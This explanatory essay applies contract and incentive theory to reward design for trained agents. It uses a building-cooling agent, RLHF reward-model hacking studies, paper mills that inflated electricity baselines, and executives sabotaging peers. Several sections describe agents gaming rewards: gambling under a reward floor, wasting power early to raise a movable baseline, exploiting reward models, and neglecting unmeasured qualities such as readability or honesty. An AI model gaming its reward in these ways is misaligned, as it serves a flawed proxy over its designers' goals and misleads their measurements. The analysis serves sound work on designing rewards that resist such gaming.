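Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance. If locks affect the chance of a break-in but not the damage once a burglar is inside, the insurer learns nothing more about the owner's precautions from the amount of damage. The owner should therefore pay a fixed deductible, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

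The signal can be something the worker doesn't control. A cooling system's operator can't change the outdoor temperature, but a reading of 130 kWh is evidence of good work on a hot day and of bad work on a mild one. In 1982, Holmström applied this reasoning to relative performance evaluation, where other workers' results show the size of a shock that affects them all. He also warns against filtering out luck too thoroughly, since an oil executive whose pay ignored the oil price would have distorted incentives to invest.

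*Common Shocks and Relative Compensation Schemes* (Magill and Quinzii, 2004) shows that a good result by others can count for or against a worker, depending on how the shock common to them all affects the evidence of effort. In the made-up figures below, a favourable shock raises everyone's chance of success.

| Effect of the shock | Shock | Success rate with high effort | Success rate with low effort | Ratio |
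|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount for everyone | Unfavourable | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| | Favourable | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Makes effort more productive | Unfavourable | 22% | 20% | 1.1 |
| | Favourable | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |

The ratio measures how strongly a success points to high effort. In the first case the ratio falls when the shock is favourable, so a successful worker should earn less when others also succeed. In the second case the worker should earn more, because the others' success shows that effort made a difference. In both cases, a worker's failure is stronger evidence of low effort when others succeed. The usual practice of subtracting the peers' average fits only the first case.

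### A trained agent doesn't need insurance

Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected reward, so r is 0 and the formula gives a share of 1 whatever the variance. Holmström notes that an employer can get the ideal effort from a worker who is indifferent to risk by letting the worker keep the whole result for a fixed fee.

For a trained agent, even the share loses its original meaning. The share matters to an employer because the employer doesn't keep what it pays out, but a designer loses nothing by giving an agent more points. An agent that gets 0.2 points per kilowatt-hour saved has the same best policy as one that gets a full point, unless the reward includes other terms. If the designer also penalizes distance from the reference policy, cutting the points per kilowatt-hour to a fifth has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty five times as large.

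Subtracting the old controller's 160 kWh on a hot day makes rewards less noisy, which speeds up learning. But it doesn't insure the agent or the designer, because the agent has no savings to protect and the designer pays the same electricity bill whether the agent's reward for a heat wave is −130 or +30. Who bears the real risk depends on contracts between people, such as the one between the building's owner and the firm that supplies the agent.

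It also doesn't matter to such an agent whether the common shock makes effort more productive, as long as its own actions don't affect the benchmark.

### How a floor makes the agent gamble

An agent that maximises expected reward can still seek or avoid risk in its results if the reward isn't linear in them. Suppose the cooling agent gets one point for each kWh it saves relative to the old controller's baseline and loses nothing for using more. One schedule always saves 1 kWh. Another is equally likely to save 5 kWh or waste 5. The second schedule saves nothing on average, but its average reward is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the agent prefers it to the first schedule's certain reward of 1.

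The agent would also accept a bet that is bad for the designer. If the second schedule wasted 50 kWh instead of 5, the agent's average reward would still be 2.5, but the designer would lose an average of 22.5 kWh a day.

Employment contracts often have such a floor because of limited liability, which means the employer can pay the worker but the worker never has to pay the employer. Pay above a threshold then works like a stock option, and *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that less noise can weaken the incentive it provides. If the threshold is far above the worker's usual results, the worker can reach it only through effort combined with good luck, so removing the luck also removes the reason to make the effort.

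The same calculation applies to a trained agent. If a change in policy raises every result by a small amount, the average reward rises by that amount times the probability of being above the threshold. With a threshold 3 kWh above the agent's average saving and a standard deviation of 2 kWh, this probability is 6.7%. If a better baseline halves the standard deviation, the probability drops to 0.13%, and the agent's incentive to improve falls to about one fiftieth of its previous level. With a threshold 3 kWh below the average, halving the standard deviation raises the probability from 93.3% to 99.9%. A designer who removes noise from a threshold reward therefore has to check whether the threshold is above or below the agent's average.

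### Sigmoid rewards and a reference response

A sigmoid has both a floor and a ceiling. With z as the agent's score minus a reference score, the reward is

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The reward is 0.5 when the agent matches the reference, and it approaches 1 far above the reference and 0 far below it. The table shows how an agent with this reward chooses between a sure score of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability.

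| Reference score | Reward for the sure 2 | Average reward for the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.74 | Sure score |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.26 | Gamble |

Both options have an average score of 2, and only the reference changes. Above the reference, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose, so it is cautious. Below it, the agent takes risks to catch up, like an ice hockey team that takes off its goalkeeper when it is a goal behind. The reference changes the agent's behaviour here even in episodes of fixed length, because the designer subtracts it from the score before applying a nonlinear function.

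The agent can take extreme gambles. With a reference of 4, it prefers a 25% chance of scoring 4 and a 75% chance of scoring −96 over a certain score of 2. The gamble has an average score of −71, but its average reward is about 0.125, slightly more than the 0.119 for the certain score.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this curve to train language models, in a method called Preference As Reward. The reference policy writes one or more answers to each prompt. For each reference answer, the method subtracts the reward model's score for that answer from its score for the agent's answer, then takes the sigmoid of the difference. The reward is the average of these sigmoids. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and under the standard model of those comparisons, each sigmoid estimates the probability that a person would prefer the agent's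 answer to that reference answer.

The gamble matters less for a language model that writes a single answer, because the reward model gives each finished answer a definite score. A higher score always means a higher reward, so the sigmoid doesn't change which answer is best, but it does change how much an improvement counts. At 4 points above the reference, a small improvement raises the reward only 7% as much as it would at the reference. Fu and colleagues consider this useful because they found high scores less trustworthy. In their runs, several methods began to hack the reward model when its score reached about 6.

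The bound also limits how much the agent can gain from rare outputs with enormous scores. With the raw score, a KL penalty had to exceed 66 points per nat to stop the agent from moving 1% of its answers to the strange string. If ordinary answers have a sigmoid reward of about 0.5, the same move gains at most 0.005, and a penalty above 0.033 per nat prevents it. But Fu and colleagues' default penalty is 0.005, so an exact optimiser would still make the move. This fits their view that hacking is unavoidable if training continues long enough.

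They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 prompts with PPO. PPO is a common policy gradient method that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the agents' answers with the reference policy's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below correct for answer length.

| Method | Win rate after one pass through the prompts | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
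|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, higher reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Several reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

After a full pass, Preference As Reward did best and training on the raw score had ruined the model. But when the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its win rate on separate test prompts, the raw score did as well as anything else. The sigmoid didn't produce a better model. It gave the developers more time to stop training before the model got worse, which is valuable when they can't measure quality often. (The abstract claims a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods. The lead over the runner-up in these results is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the correction for length.)

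Having a reference answer seems to matter, since a sigmoid without one did much worse, but one reference per prompt worked about as well as ten. The evidence that the exact curve matters is weaker. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did nearly as well as Preference As Reward after one pass, although it broke down during a second pass and Preference As Reward didn't. Reward hacking may also be partly specific to PPO. Fu and colleagues saw none when they trained with GRPO, which has no critic, and the sigmoid helped only slightly in that setting.

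### Limited liability and learning what share to offer

Shares have their original meaning again when the agent belongs to someone else and has its own costs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a user who hands questions to such an agent. The agent chooses which language model answers them and how many tokens to spend, but the user sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the agent a share β of the value of that accuracy.

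In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off at a ceiling M:

$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

Here k sets how fast accuracy rises as the agent spends tokens. If each token costs c, the agent spends tokens until the next one would cost as much as it earns. Accuracy is then M(1 − τ/β), where τ = c/(Mk). The agent spends tokens only if its share β is above τ. The user keeps (1 − β)M(1 − τ/β), which is largest at β = √τ.

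The choice of model complicates this. One experiment used maths problems and two Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, whose ceilings were 50% and 82%. The larger model cost four times as much per token, and the theory predicted that the agent would switch to it at a share of 0.37. The fitted curves give the following results:

| Share offered | Model the agent uses | Accuracy | User keeps |
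|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37 points |
| 0.37 | Larger | 70% | 45 points |

The first share is the best one for the smaller model. The user does better by offering just enough to make the agent switch.

This agent is indifferent to risk, so limited liability is the only reason to give it a share below 1. Without limited liability, the user could sell the agent the whole value of the answers for an upfront fee. By the same curves, the agent would then create a surplus of about 62 points, and the fee would pass all of it to the user. Under limited liability, the user gets 45 points. Of the difference of about 17 points, the agent keeps 14, and 3 are lost because it uses too few tokens.

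Sreenivas and Larson also tested whether both sides could learn these choices. The agent practised for 2,000 rounds on random shares and learned to switch models at 0.41 instead of the predicted 0.37. They then froze the agent, and the user tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds, observing only its own payoff. The user settled on a share close to the theoretical best.

The agent in this test was a simple learning algorithm that picked a model and a budget, not a language model trained under the contract. Each experiment used a single random seed. Larger language models prompted to make the agent's choices picked the stronger model more often as the share rose, but used too few tokens.

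Learning is harder when the employer and the agents adapt at the same time. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) warn in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* that an employer who adapts too fast will offer a share of zero before the agents have learned to refuse it. The agents then have no reason to take part, and the system collapses. The paper's remedy is to give the employer a much lower learning rate.

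Simple contracts also need less data. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) study an employer who has a sample of workers and knows each one's costs and chances of success. To find a nearly optimal share to pay, the employer needs a sample that grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss, so halving the loss takes about four times as many workers. If the employer can promise unlimited payments for particular results, no finite sample is enough.

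A designer who owns the agent can avoid the problem by training it on accuracy minus the cost of tokens. This gives the agent the same incentives as a share of 1, without anyone having to pay the agent. The reward can also be as negative as the designer likes, so limited liability applies only if the designer sets a minimum reward.

In principle, the designer could then copy Mirrlees and attach a huge penalty to a rare disaster, but most agents would never encounter the penalty in training. If a schedule ruins the compressor once in a million runs, a penalty of a million points lowers the schedule's average reward by 1 point. Yet the disaster has only about a 10% chance of happening even once in 100,000 training runs with that schedule. The few agents that did encounter the penalty would receive an enormous, noisy update.

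### Training the agent to avoid bad outcomes

The designer can also make the agent risk-averse by changing what it maximises. One option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, as the worker does when valuing a risky wage. Another is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction q of outcomes. The table compares three schedules for the cooling agent.

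| Schedule | Daily saving (kWh) | Average | Average − 0.05 × variance | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Risky | 30 on 90% of days, −20 on 10% | 25 | 13.75 | −20 |
| Lucky | 20 on 90% of days, 70 on 10% | 25 | 13.75 | 20 |

Both risk-averse objectives rank the steady schedule above the risky one, which means giving up 5 kWh a day, a fifth of the risky schedule's average saving. The variance penalty also ranks the lucky schedule below the steady one, even though the lucky schedule never does worse, because variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. CVaR avoids this mistake, but it ranks the two equally. The fraction q determines how much average saving the agent will give up to avoid risk. The steady and risky schedules tie at q = 50%, and above that the agent chooses the risky one.

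CVaR is itself a reward measured from a baseline. For outcomes X, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_q(X) = \max_t \Big( t - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - X,\, 0)\big] \Big)$$

For a fixed t, the agent loses 1/q points for every kilowatt-hour it falls short of t and gains nothing for exceeding it. This is the reverse of rewarding only savings above a baseline, and it makes the agent cautious instead of encouraging it to gamble. It also slows learning, because at q = 10% only about 100 of every 1,000 training runs fall in the tail, and the others contribute almost nothing to the update.

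Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the period over which the designer measures risk. Over a season of 100 independent days, the steady schedule saves 2,000 kWh and the risky one saves 2,500 on average. Good and bad days mostly cancel out, so even the worst 10% of seasons average about 2,240 kWh under the risky schedule. An agent trained on the CVaR of single days would give up an average of 500 kWh a season to avoid a risk that the owner would hardly notice on the season's bill. If a common shock such as a heat wave makes the bad days arrive together, they no longer cancel out, and the case for caution is stronger.

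Subtracting a baseline also affects a risk-averse agent differently from an ordinary one. Suppose one day in ten is hot, and the old controller uses 160 kWh on hot days and 100 on others.

| Schedule | Hot day (kWh) | Other days (kWh) | Average saving | CVaR of minus the meter | CVaR of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 99 | 1.9 | −150 | 1 |
| Second | 155 | 90 | 9.5 | −155 | 5 |

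If the outcome is minus the meter reading, the worst 10% of days are the hot ones, so the agent picks the first schedule, even though it uses 7.6 kWh a day more on average than the second. If the outcome is the saving, the worst days are the ones when the agent barely beats the old controller, so it picks the second schedule. An agent that maximises the average would choose the second schedule under either reward. The designer therefore has to decide whether to avoid very large bills or poor results compared with the old controller.

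Neither choice protects against a flawed proxy. Turning the fans off from noon saves 90 kWh on every hot day, so it looks both profitable and risk-free when judged by the meter alone.

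## What if the agent can move the baseline it is measured against?

The agent can't change how much power the old controller used. But suppose the designer scraps the old controller and measures savings against the building's recent consumption. The average daily use over ten days becomes the baseline for the next thirty, and on each of those thirty days the agent earns one point for every kilowatt-hour that use falls below the baseline.

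If the agent uses a steady 130 kWh a day, its baseline is 130 and it earns nothing. If it wastes 20 kWh a day during the ten days, its baseline rises to 150, and it earns 20 points on each of the next thirty days by returning to 130. The designer credits it with saving 600 kWh, although the building has used 200 kWh more than it needed.

Deducting a point for each kilowatt-hour wasted isn't enough to prevent this. One extra kilowatt-hour during the ten days raises the average by 0.1, which earns 0.1 × 30 = 3 points later, so the agent still gains 2 points after the deduction. If the agent discounts later points, spreading the waste evenly over the ten days increases its total discounted reward only when the daily discount factor γ is above about 0.94.

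### Two paper mills and their electricity baselines

The operator of New England's power grid once ran a similar scheme, which paid large customers to use less than their baseline at times of peak demand. A new customer's baseline was its average consumption for each hour of the day over five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily to a weighted average of the old baseline and the new meter reading, but it left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut demand.

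*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), issued by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, describes how a customer could exploit this. Lincoln's mill in Maine bought some of its power from the grid and generated the rest. In July 2007, during the five days that set its baseline, the mill turned down its generator in the daytime. This raised its grid purchases from about 16 to 19 megawatts (MW) and cost it about $10,000 extra.

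The mill then returned to normal and offered to cut its demand on almost every working day, at the lowest price the scheme allowed. The grid operator nearly always accepted, so the baseline hardly adjusted. It was still 17.73 MW in February 2008. The scheme paid out $445,901. The mill received about 85% of this, which was 38 times what it had spent on raising the baseline. FERC found that the mill had never changed its operations to reduce demand, ordered it to repay its share, and imposed a $5 million penalty.

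FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services, issued the same day, concerns a consultancy that proposed the same method to a larger mill in Rumford, Maine. Its managing member, Richard Silkman, and the mill expected the extra purchases to cost about $120,000, and he told the mill it could earn this back within a week. The first day's payment was $36,193, so four days at that rate would cover the cost. The consultancy acknowledged that it hadn't expected the mill to reduce its consumption.

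These findings come from a regulator, not a court. The Rumford mill settled in 2013, agreeing to a $10 million penalty and the return of $2.8 million in profits, but FERC's enforcement office accepted about $3 million in total because the mill was bankrupt (Troutman Energy Report, *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation*, 2013). Silkman and his firm agreed to pay $1,475,000 over seven years (Portland Press Herald, *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled*, 2020).

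The grid operator had a reason to leave out some days. If it had counted them, a customer that really did cut its demand would have lowered its own baseline and earned less for the next cut. But counting them would also have gradually lowered the inflated baselines. If each new day had a weight of 10%, for example, nine tenths of Lincoln's extra 3 MW would have disappeared within 22 working days.

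### Factories that produced more waste gas

An agent may also be able to manipulate its baseline for as long as it is being paid. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, factories could earn tradable credits by destroying greenhouse gases they would otherwise have released. A factory that generated more waste gas could therefore destroy more of it for credit.

*Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) examines four Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Two of the projects at first used a method with safeguards against inflating the amount of waste gas. A rule change in June 2011, backdated to January 2010, removed the safeguards. Credits were then worth more than €10 each, far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

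Waste generation at these projects jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. At all four plants, it rose just when operators could earn more credits by producing more waste. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than higher production. The plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

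The timing makes coincidence unlikely, but it isn't proof of what the operators intended. Anja Kollmuss, who helped analyse the plants, says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers can't prove fraud and can only point to the facts.

The evidence from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a larger Kyoto scheme for developing countries, is more mixed. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. However, Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports a study in which some plants received too many credits and others too few, and the errors may have cancelled out. Even if the total was about right, the plants that had increased production during the baseline period still gained from doing so.

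### When good results raise the next target

A designer might respond by updating the baseline every day and leaving no day out. Let b_t be the baseline on day t and u_t the power the agent uses. The agent earns b_t − u_t, and the next day's baseline is

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,b_t + \eta\,u_t$$

where η is the weight on the latest day. Saving one kilowatt-hour today earns 1 point now but lowers the baseline by η tomorrow, by η(1 − η) the day after, and so on. After discounting, the saving is worth

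$$1 - \frac{\eta\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}$$

This is positive, so the agent no longer gains by wasting power. But with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is only 0.09 points per kilowatt-hour saved, so the agent hardly gains from saving power either. Suppose the reward also includes comfort, and a new schedule would save 10 kWh a day but reduce comfort by 1 point a day. The designer would want the new schedule, but the agent keeps the old one because the saving adds only 0.92 points to its reward. A lower γ strengthens the incentive to save, because future baselines count for less. At γ = 0.9, each kilowatt-hour saved is worth 0.53 points.

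Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces the discussion to Soviet planning, where a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later. The result is harsher in Bhaskar's own model, where the employer can't induce any level of effort today between the lowest and highest possible.

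The effect also appears in experiments. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that workers held back substantially when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated this behaviour, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

Workers hold back because effort is unpleasant. Effort isn't unpleasant for the cooling agent, but any other term in its reward, such as comfort or a penalty for distance from the reference policy, can also make it hold back. If the reward contained only the saving, the agent would still make every saving it could, since 0.09 points are better than none.

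Emission credits had this problem too. Some methods for crediting nitric acid plants measured savings of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, against the plant's own past emissions. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* reports that the board of the Clean Development Mechanism withdrew two of these methods in 2013 over concerns that they discouraged improvements that were already economically viable. A plant that made such improvements before its baseline was measured would have had a lower baseline.

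The simplest remedy is to set the baseline in advance and not change it. This is difficult for a planner or an employer, who will be tempted to raise the target after seeing good results. The designer of an agent can do it more easily, by fixing the baseline in the training code for the whole run.

### Executives and their peer groups

An agent can also manipulate a benchmark made up of other people's results. Many companies pay their chief executive according to how the company does compared with a group of peers, which filters out shocks common to the industry. But this also lets the executive gain from harming the peers. Suppose a price cut costs the company $10 million in profit and its rival $15 million. The shareholders lose $10 million, but the company gains $5 million relative to its rival.

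Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, tested whether this danger discourages companies from using such pay by comparing members of illegal cartels with other companies. Cartel members agree on their market strategies, so their executives have less freedom to start a price war. If fear of sabotage discourages relative performance evaluation, cartel members should use it more than other companies do.

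The sample covered 2,026 large companies from 1998 to 2014, of which 106 belonged to a detected cartel at some point. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other companies to use relative performance evaluation. They were about 130% more likely to use it in the more concentrated industries, where a few companies dominate and each can hurt the others more, but there was no difference in the less concentrated industries. Cartel members also picked peers with more similar products.

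Companies were about five times as likely as usual to drop this kind of pay in the year the authorities broke up their cartel. Companies dropped it in less than 2% of observations, so even a fivefold rise leaves the rate below 10%.

Cartel members were no more likely than other companies to use as a benchmark a broad index such as the S&P 500, which a single company can hardly affect, and they didn't abandon such indices when the cartel ended. Among companies outside cartels, but not among members, peer-based pay was associated with higher sales, costs and advertising, all possible signs of aggressive competition. Cartel membership also predicted later use of relative performance evaluation, but using it didn't predict joining a cartel.

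This pattern fits the fear of sabotage better than the alternatives the researchers considered, but it is indirect evidence. The data include only cartels that authorities caught, and the end of a cartel changes much else about a company. Bloomfield and colleagues say they can't be sure sabotage explains the change in pay.

A price cut hurts all of a company's competitors, whether or not they belong to its peer group, but poaching staff can hurt just one. If an employee earns a competitor $300,000 a year more than they cost it, a company that hires them and pays them $50,000 a year more than they are worth to it loses $50,000 a year, while the competitor loses $300,000. Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues (2025), in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition*, looked for this kind of poaching in the résumés of employees who changed employers between 2009 and 2019. The sample included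 1,113 companies and 4,359 of their rivals.

In a given year, companies hired at least one person from 41% of the peers in their executives' pay plans and from 15% of their other rivals. Most of this gap probably exists because companies choose similar companies as peers, and similar companies hire each other's staff anyway, rather than because of sabotage. Comparing the same two companies in years with and without the peer relationship reduces the gap to 3.1 percentage points. That is still about 20% of the usual rate, or about five extra hires a year for a typical plan with 17 peers.

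The details also point towards sabotage. The increase was largest for skilled and long-serving employees, who are hard to replace, and when relative performance made up more of the chief executive's pay. The peers didn't hire more staff from the company, though they probably would have if the two businesses had simply become more alike. The company also didn't hire more from companies it used only to set the level of executive pay. Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues still warn that causality and intent are hard to establish.

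An executive can also benefit from the choice of peers. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set* (Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans, 2021) used an algorithm to build a peer group for each company whose past stock returns best matched the company's own. Companies whose real peer groups filtered out less risk than the artificial ones tended to have peers that were easier to beat, especially when corporate governance was weak. An agent that can choose which days or test cases count in a comparison has a similar opportunity.

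### Which baselines can a trained agent move?

The executives, mill managers and plant operators could read the rules, but an agent can exploit rules without understanding them. Suppose each training episode covers all forty days of the first example. Episodes in which the agent happens to use more power during the first ten days tend to have higher returns, so an ordinary policy gradient method reinforces the waste.

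If each episode lasts one day and the designer updates the baseline between episodes, the extra points arrive in later episodes, so training doesn't attribute them to the earlier waste. For the same reason, a trainer can safely subtract a running average of past scores inside the policy gradient update. The danger arises when the agent's actions affect a baseline that is part of the return it is trained to maximise.

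| Baseline | How the agent can move it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own recent results | Do badly while the designer is measuring |
| The average result of other agents in the building | Make the others do worse, for example by overusing shared chilled water |
| A reference policy refreshed from the agent | Change a little in every round |
| A frozen policy, starting from the state the agent leaves behind | Leave a state in which that policy does badly |
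| A frozen policy, simulated from a fixed start with recorded weather | It can't, unless the designer refits the simulation to data the agent has influenced |

Refreshing the reference policy is a particular problem when the designer uses it as an anchor. For a single decision with a KL penalty of weight λ, the policy that maximises the penalised proxy reward is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\tilde{R}(a)/\lambda}$$

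If the designer then makes this policy the new reference and trains again, the result picks up the same factor a second time. After k rounds it is

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{k\tilde{R}(a)/\lambda}$$

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, k rounds with a penalty of λ produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of λ/k. Suppose the original reference policy writes a strange string once in a billion answers, and the proxy scores that string 2λ points higher than every other answer. After one round, the agent writes it about once in 135 million answers. After ten rounds, it writes the string in about a third of its answers, although no single round moved the agent far from that round's reference.

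A frozen reference policy prevents this drift, but a weak frozen reference keeps holding the agent back. The designer can compromise by updating the reference only after people have checked the new version for quality the proxy doesn't measure.

The evidence from firms shows what people do with a baseline they can move, but it doesn't involve trained agents. The survey experiment by Gao and colleagues did involve a trained model, and it supports the concern about baselines made from other results. But it didn't test whether an agent would learn to do badly at first to look better later.

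### A close benchmark or one the agent can't move

The benchmarks that filter out luck best are often the easiest to manipulate. Direct competitors share most of a company's shocks, as Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo point out, but the company can also harm them more easily than it can harm companies in other industries. Some boards seem to avoid the problem by not using a peer benchmark. In Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans's study, companies that had a good peer group available but didn't use it were typically in concentrated industries.

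The choice is easier for a trained agent, which normally isn't averse to a noisy reward. Suppose the building's recent use has a correlation of 0.9 with the effect of luck on today's meter reading, and a fixed formula based on the outdoor temperature has a correlation of 0.6. With the best weight on each, subtracting recent use leaves 19% of the variance that luck causes, and subtracting the formula leaves 64%. If luck is the main source of noise, the designer needs about 3.4 times as many training runs with the formula as with recent use to get equally precise updates.

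More runs cost computing time. They don't fix a baseline that the agent can move, because further training only makes the agent better at moving it. So unless training runs are very expensive, the formula is the better choice. (Thresholds are an exception, because noise then changes the agent's incentives as well as the speed of learning.)

A fixed formula also goes out of date. If a new tenant fills two empty floors and adds 40 kWh a day, every policy scores 40 points less per day. In episodes of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the reported savings too low. The designer can train the agent on the fixed formula and use a separate, updated baseline to report savings. The updated baseline can't distort the agent's behaviour as long as it never enters the reward.

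A designer can check whether the agent can move a baseline by running two very different policies through the same weather in a simulator and comparing the resulting baselines. In the first example, the steady policy produces a baseline of 130 kWh and the wasteful one produces a baseline of 150 kWh.

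## Which incentive designs from other fields carry over to trained agents?

The paper mills and chief executives already wanted money before anyone designed incentives for them. Economists take such preferences as given, and usually also assume that workers dislike effort and risk and can refuse the job. An incentive design that relies on one of these assumptions may have no effect on an agent that doesn't meet it.

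*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) identifies the source of preferences as the main difference between human workers and trained agents. An employer has to work with whatever the worker already prefers, while a designer chooses the agent's goal. The designer and the agent can still come into conflict when the reward is a flawed proxy for what the designer wants. A language model is an intermediate case. It starts from a reference policy with strong tendencies, which persist if the designer penalises distance from that policy, so the reward creates only some of the model's preferences.

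The other assumptions mostly don't hold for trained agents. A trained agent dislikes effort and risk only if the designer builds that in, but its computing time is limited, so tasks still compete for that time. It also can't refuse the job during training, unless it can end an episode early.

### Two tasks and one measure

When an agent has limited resources, rewarding a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace this multi-tasking problem to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In 1992, George Baker showed that pay distorts effort whenever the performance measure tracks the employer's goal imperfectly.

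Suppose a coding agent has a fixed budget of tokens, and the designer values correct code and readable code equally. Each quality equals the square root of the share of effort the agent spends on it, so the first bit of effort helps most. The agent maximises

$$\tilde{w}_1\sqrt{e_1} + \tilde{w}_2\sqrt{e_2}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 = 1$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of effort and the effective weights w̃₁ and w̃₂ are how much each quality counts for the agent. At the best split, moving a little effort either way gains nothing. This requires w̃₁/√e₁ = w̃₂/√e₂, so each share is proportional to the square of its weight. Tests measure correctness, but nobody measures readability, so its weight may fall.

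| Weight on readability (correctness = 1) | Effort on correctness / readability | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 64% / 36% | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 80% / 20% | 1.34 |
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 1.00 |

When the weight on readability is halved, the agent spends 60% less effort on readability, but the total value falls by only 5% because the agent shifts that effort to making the code more correct.

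Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measured task, for example by paying a teacher a fixed salary. This works if the teacher would teach creative problem-solving anyway. Whether it works for a trained agent depends on where the agent's effective weights come from.

### A distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. A task has several qualities, and the evaluation measures only some of them. For a measured quality, the effective weight is a mixture:

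$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i + \lambda\,r_i$$

Here w_i is the true weight, r_i is the weight in the reward, and λ is how much the reward drives the agent, rather than preferences it has already absorbed from the designer. An unmeasured quality earns no reward, so r_i = 0 and only the first term remains. In the coding example with a weight of 0.5, λ = 0.5 and the reward gives correctness its true weight.

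The distortion index is D_i = w̃_i/w_i, which is 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability in that case. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index and get less effort than the designer would choose. They suggest calculating the index before deployment, using surveys to estimate the true weights and the gradient of the reward model to find the reward's weights. For instance, if raters reward pleasing answers more than they should, the designer could use the index to predict flattery.

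The index is less informative than claimed. A measured quality is said to get too much effort exactly when its index is above 1, but the qualities compete for a fixed total of effort. Suppose three qualities have equal true weights and indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5. If output is the square root of effort, the first quality gets 12% of the effort, although its ideal share is 33%. In this example, a quality gets too much effort only if its index is above 1.87, the root mean square of the three indices.

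The index can also fail to rank qualities by effort when their true weights differ. For example, a quality with a true weight of 4 and an index of 0.8 gets more effort than one with a true weight of 1 and an index of 1.2. With square-root output, the index does rank qualities by the ratio of actual to ideal effort.

Wang and Huang derive their results from five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny:

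- The quality of a task has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- The number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools the agent can combine.

The proofs need more than this. They assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities, that effort on one quality doesn't affect another, and that the agent has absorbed the true weights in the right proportions. (Wang and Huang argue that links between qualities would weaken the distortion without removing it.)

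The second axiom alone doesn't imply distortion. If an evaluator's score is the true weighted sum of correctness and readability, it has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures, but an agent that maximises it still divides its effort ideally. Distortion arises when the score omits qualities or weights them wrongly.

The proofs also assume that every measured quality has a positive weight in the reward, which excludes Holmström and Milgrom's fixed salary. If the designer in the coding example stops rewarding correctness, both effective weights are 0.5 and effort returns to 50/50. Removing the reward could suit a language model that already writes readable code, but an agent that starts from random parameters has no absorbed preferences, so it learns nothing without a reward.

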